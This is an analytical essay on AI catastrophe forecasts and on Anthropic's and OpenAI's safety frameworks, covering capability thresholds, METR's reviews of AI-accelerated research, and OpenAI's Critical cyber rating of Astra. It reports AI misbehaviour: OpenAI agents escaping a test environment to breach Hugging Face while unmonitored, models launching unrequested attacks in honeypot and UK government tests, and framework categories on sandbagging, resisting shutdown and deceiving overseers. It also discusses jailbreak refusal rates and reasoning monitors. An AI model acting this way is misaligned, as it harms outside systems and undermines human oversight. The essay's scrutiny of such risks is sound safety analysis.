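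| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Participants had months to debate and were rewarded for persuasive arguments, but the two groups barely moved towards each other. Their estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction differed by a factor of about eight.

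The Delphi estimates are far higher than the tournament's, mostly because the questions differ. According to Saeri and colleagues, tournament estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's top severity level requires one million deaths, or none if the financial loss is large enough. Quoting a probability of "catastrophe" without its threshold can therefore lead to an error of a factor of a hundred.

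In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts on the tournament's short-term questions that had come due. The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the results did not show whose extinction estimate to believe. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent.

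### Whether a track record carries over

A sceptic can object that skill at forecasting ordinary events could never have carried over to catastrophes without precedent. Someone may forecast elections very well by starting from how often something has happened in past elections, but that method gives no guidance when the event has never happened. Very small probabilities are also nearly impossible to score, and extinction provides no series of similar events to score them against. Even with a hundred independent threats, each with a 3 percent chance of happening, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of them happened, so a hundred harmless outcomes would only just count against the 3 percent estimate.

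This objection is largely right about good scores. An expert who scores well on seed questions about existing AI systems has shown some knowledge and a sense of its limits, but has not shown that a 3 percent estimate of extinction risk is better than a 0.4 percent one.

Bad scores are more informative than good ones, because if an expert's ranges miss the truth six times in ten on familiar questions, there is little reason to expect them to do better on harder questions without feedback. Cooke's method is therefore more convincing as a way to reduce the influence of overconfident experts than as a guarantee that the remaining experts are reliable. The Delphi study could have included a short test of this kind with little extra work.

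Researchers can also ask about steps on the way to a catastrophe, such as whether AI will pass a particular test by a particular date. They can score these forecasts, unlike forecasts of extinction, and some extinction estimates depend on such steps. The mathematics result gives forecasters reason to revise a low estimate of AI risk if they based it on slow progress, but not if they expected rapid progress and thought people would keep the systems under control. To use this evidence, a panel has to record why its members chose their numbers, as the Delphi study did, because a colour or percentage alone doesn't show their reasons.

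## Anthropic's safety levels and its threshold for AI-accelerated research

The experts in the Delphi study estimated how likely AI catastrophes were, but nobody had agreed to act on their answers. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of tiers with if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards.

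Each set of safeguards had its own AI Safety Level (ASL), modelled on biosafety levels. In a post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It planned to define the upper levels as it learned more. This was reasonable when language models were little more than chat programs, but it meant that Anthropic would be writing its strictest rules shortly before they applied to its own products, when it would have the most to lose from strict rules.

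The first policy also mentioned a safety buffer, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the danger. According to the version history on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer. The company could not predict capabilities confidently enough with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

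### Claude Opus 4 and the third level

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The threshold for these safeguards concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with fairly modest resources and expertise. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Applying safeguards on this basis is precautionary assignment, and OpenAI has since used similar "cannot rule out" wording.

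The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. ASL-3 also required better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had narrowed this security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic was about to have to meet the standard.

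Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But a model that answers test questions well may still be little help to someone trying to grow a pathogen, so the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

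Assigning a safety level as a precaution worked fairly well within Anthropic, since the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost. It was less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and other developers to act, but its own uncertainty was a weak argument for imposing costs on a whole industry.

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had one threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, similar to what the higher tier would have required. Anthropic assigned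 the tier by its best estimate but took some of the precautions of the tier above. This was a sensible compromise, though the tier alone did not show how close the decision was.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons: the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and no company could meet the upper levels' requirements alone. To illustrate the third, it cited the research organisation RAND, which says a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

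Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He points out that Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company. He had already argued that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin similarly charged that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk.

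In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing other decisions the company had made, including strict filtering of biological content and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions were costly. They are good evidence of what Anthropic is willing to do, but they don't answer Calvin's question about its binding obligations.

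Anthropic's better defence is that it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. Admitting that a promise is unworkable is more honest than quietly redefining it. Anthropic also clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But every company has that freedom, and an advance commitment is valuable because it still applies when pausing has become expensive.

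Anthropic's later system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, use two weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had revised the threshold for novel weapons two weeks earlier, in version 3.3 of its policy, which makes this judgement harder to compare with previous ones. Version 3.3 was the latest on Anthropic's policy page at the start of July. Version 2.2, from May 2025, has not been in force since the February rewrite.

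### Two years of progress in one

The research threshold is meant to give early warning of AI systems speeding up their own development. If they do much of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to check a model before it helps build the next one. Researchers call the full version of this process recursive self-improvement.

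Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the two ways to meet the threshold under the current policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on how fast Anthropic's models improve. The company must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline rate, and three conditions apply:

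- The comparison is with both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

An earlier wording of the threshold, in version 3.0, described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities.

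The difference can be large. Suppose programming takes half of a research project's time and waiting for training runs takes the other half. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes 0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5 ≈ 0.54 of its original time. The programmers are 12 times as productive, but the project is only about 1.85 times as fast, which falls short of a doubling.

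This threshold also differs from the one for Opus 4, which concerned what an existing model could do. Because it uses the word "expect", Anthropic can meet it before any model has shown a doubling, if it believes one is coming. Similarly, WHO can declare a pandemic emergency based on a high risk of wide spread.

### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had already criticised Anthropic's evidence about automated research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the February Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which the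 second route to the threshold covers.

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July 2026. In the public version, published in August, the company said that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2.

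METR calculated from figures in the private report that the acceleration was a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore only narrowly true, just as a tornado of exactly 200 mph falls narrowly short of EF5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and told readers that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

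METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's August decision was therefore defensible on a best estimate, but it was less cautious than the decision on Opus 4. If Anthropic had applied the Opus 4 rule to research, a plausible factor above 2 would have been enough for the higher tier.

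A second METR report, also published on 5 November, covered Anthropic's progress up to October. METR spent about 11 weeks examining training records, staff surveys and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

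The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

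Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding newer unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card. Someone looking only at public releases could still argue that one strong model, Mythos, had caused a one-time jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a related objection, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* considers the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If 5 of those points came from a one-off gain, the remaining 14 would be only 1.4 times the old rate. Ord's own estimate is also about 1.4.

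The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, which Anthropic had redacted, leaving only the benchmark scores public. If he is right, Ord's objection weakens the public case for that conclusion more than it weakens METR's full case, though few people outside METR and Anthropic can tell how much more.

A slow period before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the acceleration. The speed-up looks smaller compared with other companies' models, which might mean Anthropic was partly catching up. The policy's comparison includes the fastest earlier period of sustained progress, so a doubling from an unusually slow start should not be enough to meet the threshold.

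METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, but the estimate was subjective and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. That would meet the policy's condition about the cause of the acceleration fairly easily.

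Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight.

Evidence about further acceleration was weaker. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next year, but its view changed several times as it received more information. An unrecognised bottleneck could slow progress enough that the threshold's third condition would not be met.

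### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers could see the main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

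Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also acknowledged that these details are commercially valuable.

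His safety argument is plausible for a description of a new training method, but it is harder to apply to the size of the acceleration, because knowing the size would do little to help a competitor reproduce it. METR's review suggests that the public August report could at least have given the figure as "roughly two" without revealing a method.

METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its involvement is clearly better than a company rating itself alone. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, so the public got a second opinion without most of the information needed to evaluate it.

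### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, includes a prospectus, in which a company describes its business and risks to investors. Anthropic amended the statement twice in the next 15 days. Zinner compared what Anthropic told investors about accelerating research in the three versions.

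| Date | Wording about acceleration and the threshold |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| 2 November | Anthropic has failed to identify one in time before. It "may imminently meet" the threshold but has designated no current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold. The statement about current models is gone, and the admission about the past remains |

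In the last version, Anthropic says it made its decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it has observed from current models.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, however, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not think it close to replacing the company's researchers. The two documents are consistent because the second route depends on progress across several models, including future ones. But someone who read only the system card would not have learned that the company was about to declare the threshold met. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

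Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had similarly concluded from its assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This does not contradict her colleagues' view of the July models, since the assessment ran to October.

It is less clear what the determination requires of Anthropic. The policy describes plans to record all critical AI development and to use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also calls for ambitious security research and more systematic checks of whether models pursue unintended goals. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to the November filing, Anthropic was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

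Anthropic had told investors a week earlier that it might soon meet the threshold, so it had less reason to need time to respond than a company caught by surprise. The threshold exists to give early warning, and it would have been more useful if Anthropic had decided in advance on the main consequences of meeting it, as it had for ASL-3.

### Deciding on a forecast

The filing gives a good reason not to wait until a doubling appears in the data: many of the indicators lag. A model's benchmark scores reflect research that people and AI systems finished before or during its training. Analysts then need scores from several models to tell a lasting change from a single jump.

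Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles, and its indicators take six months to show this. By then it has made a year's worth of progress at the old rate, or more if the rate has kept rising. A threshold that required a confirmed doubling would come too late, as Japan's old level 7 did.

Safeguards also take time to build. If better security takes a year to build, a company has to start a year before the danger arrives, when it may have only a forecast to go on. Starting too early wastes some money and effort, but a delay could leave a powerful model easy to steal or a research programme moving too fast for anyone to follow. Anthropic has admitted that it previously recognised an acceleration only after it had happened, which strengthens the case for acting on forecasts.

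Forecasts of how future models would score were among the redacted material, so outsiders cannot check them. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Without a date, it is hard to say what would show the determination to be wrong. By contrast, when Japan's nuclear regulator rated Fukushima at Level 7, it published the release estimates behind the rating.

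Reliance on forecasts also gives a company more control over when it declares a threshold met, because it can delay by doubting its forecasts or move early by trusting them. An early declaration could bring costly obligations and attract regulators, but investors might welcome rapid progress. There is no evidence that the share sale influenced Anthropic's decision, and legal liability for misleading investors gives the company a reason to disclose carefully. But the timing makes an outside check more important.

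McCandlish said on 5 November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, including where it stood relative to the policy. A useful analysis would include a forecast that people could later score, such as the expected rise in the capabilities index over the next six months. If publishing the forecast would help competitors, Anthropic could give METR the dated figures in confidence and let METR later publish how accurate they were.

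## OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its model Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first time it had used its highest capability level. For more than three weeks before that, it had said only that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. OpenAI applied the level to a model it had already built, whereas Anthropic declared its research threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

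### From four levels to two

OpenAI introduced its levels in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. It planned to rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It would score each model without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was High or lower.

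The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI explained that the lower levels had no practical role in its work. This explanation is a little odd, because Medium had been the limit for release. OpenAI now judges instead whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A High model needs such safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

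OpenAI had a good reason to drop the second score, which testers would have obtained by repeating the same tests after adding safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would then score low, even if a determined user could get around the refusals. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. But unlike Medium, "sufficiently" has no written definition, and OpenAI does not publish the probability of failure it will accept, whereas aircraft regulators do. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure more sensible than the old one, but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

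OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but the least careful competitor can still influence OpenAI's standard.

Under the 2025 version, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version used the same dollar range but referred only to "many individuals" instead of thousands, so the new definition is clearer. But its economic threshold is much higher than its threshold for casualties. At $6 million per death, the value Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents, $200 billion is equivalent to about 33,000 deaths.

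OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes the two levels mainly by whether the risk is new. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon has High capability, because terrorists could already attempt this and more of them might now succeed. A model that helps an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen has Critical capability.

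A High model could therefore do more damage than a Critical one. Ten attacks with a known weapon that each killed 2,000 people would cause twice as many deaths as one novel attack that killed 10,000. OpenAI still has reason to treat novel threats more strictly, because vaccines and other defences are much weaker against them and there are no past cases from which to estimate the damage.

For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI defines Critical as full automation, shown by either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the rate of progress. If OpenAI needed three months to confirm the second condition, AI would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this condition a lagging indicator. The first condition is meant to give earlier warning, but the framework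 does not specify a test for "superhuman".

### The measurability criterion

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for a risk that meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A realistic way for the harm to reach OpenAI's definition |
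| Net new | An outcome people could not achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody could feasibly repair |

The second criterion can be met by measuring a proxy for the harm. A test of hacking skill is a proxy for a catastrophic cyberattack, much as a collapsed house is a proxy for strong shaking in an earthquake. But a hazard with no good proxy gets no threshold, however severe it might be.

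In 2025, three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five other hazards into "research categories", which it studies but does not set levels for.

| Research category | The concern | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | A model carries out a long series of harmful actions without direction | Report on safeguards against the model itself, if it is High or Critical in a tracked category |
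| Sandbagging | A model performs differently in tests than in real use | Find tests that overcome this, or assume a conservative upper bound |
| Autonomous replication | A model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown | Start tracking it with thresholds |
| Undermining safeguards | A model deceives its overseers or sabotages controls | Show that the safeguards would withstand this |
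| Nuclear and radiological | A model helps someone build such a weapon | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI says its accounts of how autonomy and replication could cause severe harm are not yet mature enough. It also says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material make nuclear weapons hard to build. These are fair reasons not to invent a threshold, because a meaningless test could falsely reassure people.

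They are weaker reasons to omit default precautions such as WHO's advice to treat unidentified outbreak samples as infectious. OpenAI does something similar for sandbagging by allowing for a conservative upper bound, and it could do the same for other hazards it cannot yet test.

The danger of leaving autonomy without a threshold became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 framework had warned about almost exactly this combination of dangerous hacking skills and the ability to act autonomously for long periods. A model with both might get past OpenAI's isolated test environments and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to manage every other risk.

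*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A threshold for autonomy might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI could have underestimated the model's autonomy too. Compulsory monitoring for any model with strong hacking skills would have depended less on a correct estimate.

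### Why persuasion left the framework

In 2023 OpenAI had a full scale of capability levels for persuasion. A Low model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a High model was comparable to a "country-wide change agent". A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

Persuasion is easier to measure than most of the research categories. OpenAI's 2023 document sketched tests of whether people changed their political opinions or gave money to charity after talking to a model. The resulting harm is harder to count and fits poorly into a definition based on deaths and financial losses, because a manipulated election may kill nobody and have no obvious financial effect.

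OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company now handles persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning, investigating misuse, and describing in its Model Spec how its models should behave.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that society could not cope with persuasion at the old Critical level. He accepts that other teams and institutions should handle Medium risks, but thinks OpenAI remains responsible for High and Critical ones. His case is strongest for the Critical level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything could presumably talk OpenAI's own staff into removing its safeguards, which would increase the risk in every tracked category. OpenAI could have kept the Critical threshold for persuasion and moved the lower ones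 elsewhere. It does address harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for legal compliance.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI had been preparing for High cyber capability since at least late 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that the company's models had gone from scoring 27 percent on a set of hacking exercises in August to 76 percent in November, and that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a released model as High in cyber capability in February 2026.

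Six months later, OpenAI faced the same question about the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that after a few days of testing it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. This was close to Anthropic's precautionary assignment for Claude Opus 4, although OpenAI did not yet formally rate Astra as Critical.

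OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training. Constantin reports that the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to computing needs. For two weeks, OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

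The tier thus changed what OpenAI did, and the change required some sacrifice, but the company may not have done everything the framework required. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI halted part of the work but continued smaller-scale training, and it restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical.

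OpenAI's best argument is that it had put new safety and security requirements in place by 28 August, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare them with. The framework lists detailed security controls only for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it appears not to have done so.

### The evidence for Critical

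A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's makers do not know about) of all severity levels, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The 2023 wording of the first condition covered "all software projects", and no tester could check them all. "Many" is a more usable standard, although OpenAI has not said how many it means.

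On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company presented three main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | How it compares with the first condition |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | A perfect score | Tests known flaws, and the model may have seen the answers in training |
| Newer internal benchmark | Far better than OpenAI's previous model, plus two unknown flaws found along the way | Covers 20 serious flaws in a single piece of software |
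| Expert-led assessments | Working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system, using unknown flaws | Covers two kinds of system, with no account of how much the experts helped |

The public benchmark is the weakest evidence, because a perfect score means the test has saturated. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built the internal version from more recently disclosed flaws to reduce this problem. Someone had still already found those flaws, so the two that Astra discovered itself are more relevant to the threshold than its score.

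The expert-led assessments match the wording best because they involved real, well-defended systems and previously unreported flaws. But they covered only two systems, and the condition requires "many". In its announcement, OpenAI paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is a lower standard. If an expert chose the target and redirected the model once or twice, the result would meet the paraphrase but not the original. OpenAI published no comparable demonstration of the second condition, in which the model carries out a complete attack given a general goal.

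The published evidence makes it likely that the Critical rating is correct, but doesn't quite establish it. OpenAI was still right to assign that rating. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in ordinary use, so a model that can break into both can probably break into much else. Wrongly rating a model Critical also does far less harm than wrongly rating it High.

### Restricted release

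OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to make the model generally available soon, but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It would then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme meant to help defenders find and fix flaws.

One safeguard is the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, refused 59 percent. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would get past the refusals at least once with a probability of

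1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The real risk should be lower because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. *Path to Astra* does not estimate how often an attacker would get past all of these layers, the figure most relevant to whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

A second danger is that the model attacks something without being asked. OpenAI tested this with "honeypots", which are traps that let a model break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard assigned task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of tests. Astra did not try to break in during any test.

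### What outsiders could verify

In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its ratings, although its own advisory group and leadership would decide how often. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision on a model, but the board can reverse that decision.

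OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on Astra. The public could not repeat the tests, because OpenAI's published results came from a version with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI was reporting the two flaws from the internal benchmark to the software's maintainers, who could confirm that the flaws were real but not that Astra had found them unaided.

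In late September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published results from its own tests of a pre-release version of Astra, run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

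These results seem to contradict OpenAI's honeypot tests, in which Astra behaved much better than Sol. This may be partly because OpenAI counted attempts, while the institute counted completed attacks. If Sol tried in 60 percent of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those attempts, it would complete an attack in 6 percent of runs. Astra is more skilled, so it could try half as often and still complete far more attacks.

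Even so, Astra must have tried in at least 29.2 percent of the institute's runs, so the result of zero in OpenAI's traps did not reliably indicate how the model would behave elsewhere. The institute's figures come from a simulation with some protections removed and are not the rate in ordinary use, but they show why a developer's own safety tests need an outside check, preferably before release.

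Outsiders can confirm that a model has reached a capability level more easily than they can confirm that it has not. One successful attack on a well-defended system demonstrates a skill, but a failed attack may only mean that the testers used the wrong method, so OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Ratings below Critical therefore need outside scrutiny the most. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the company had not given that rating to the model that broke into Hugging Face.

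### The preparedness team and the rewrite

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face breach. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The company reportedly described the change as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

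OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects. They differ on whether this amounts to disbanding the team.

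In 2023 OpenAI gave the team specific duties, including reporting monthly to the company's leadership and board and searching for risks that nobody had yet listed. Specialists may well judge their own category better than a central team could, but someone also has to look for dangers that cross categories, as the Hugging Face breach did by involving both hacking and autonomy. Jain may be able to do this, although OpenAI's statement did not say whose job it was.

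On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Rewriting the framework is better than keeping rules that lack a Critical standard. Doing so while a model is crossing the top threshold may lead people to suspect that OpenAI will fit the new rules to its product, although it did apply the existing threshold to Astra.

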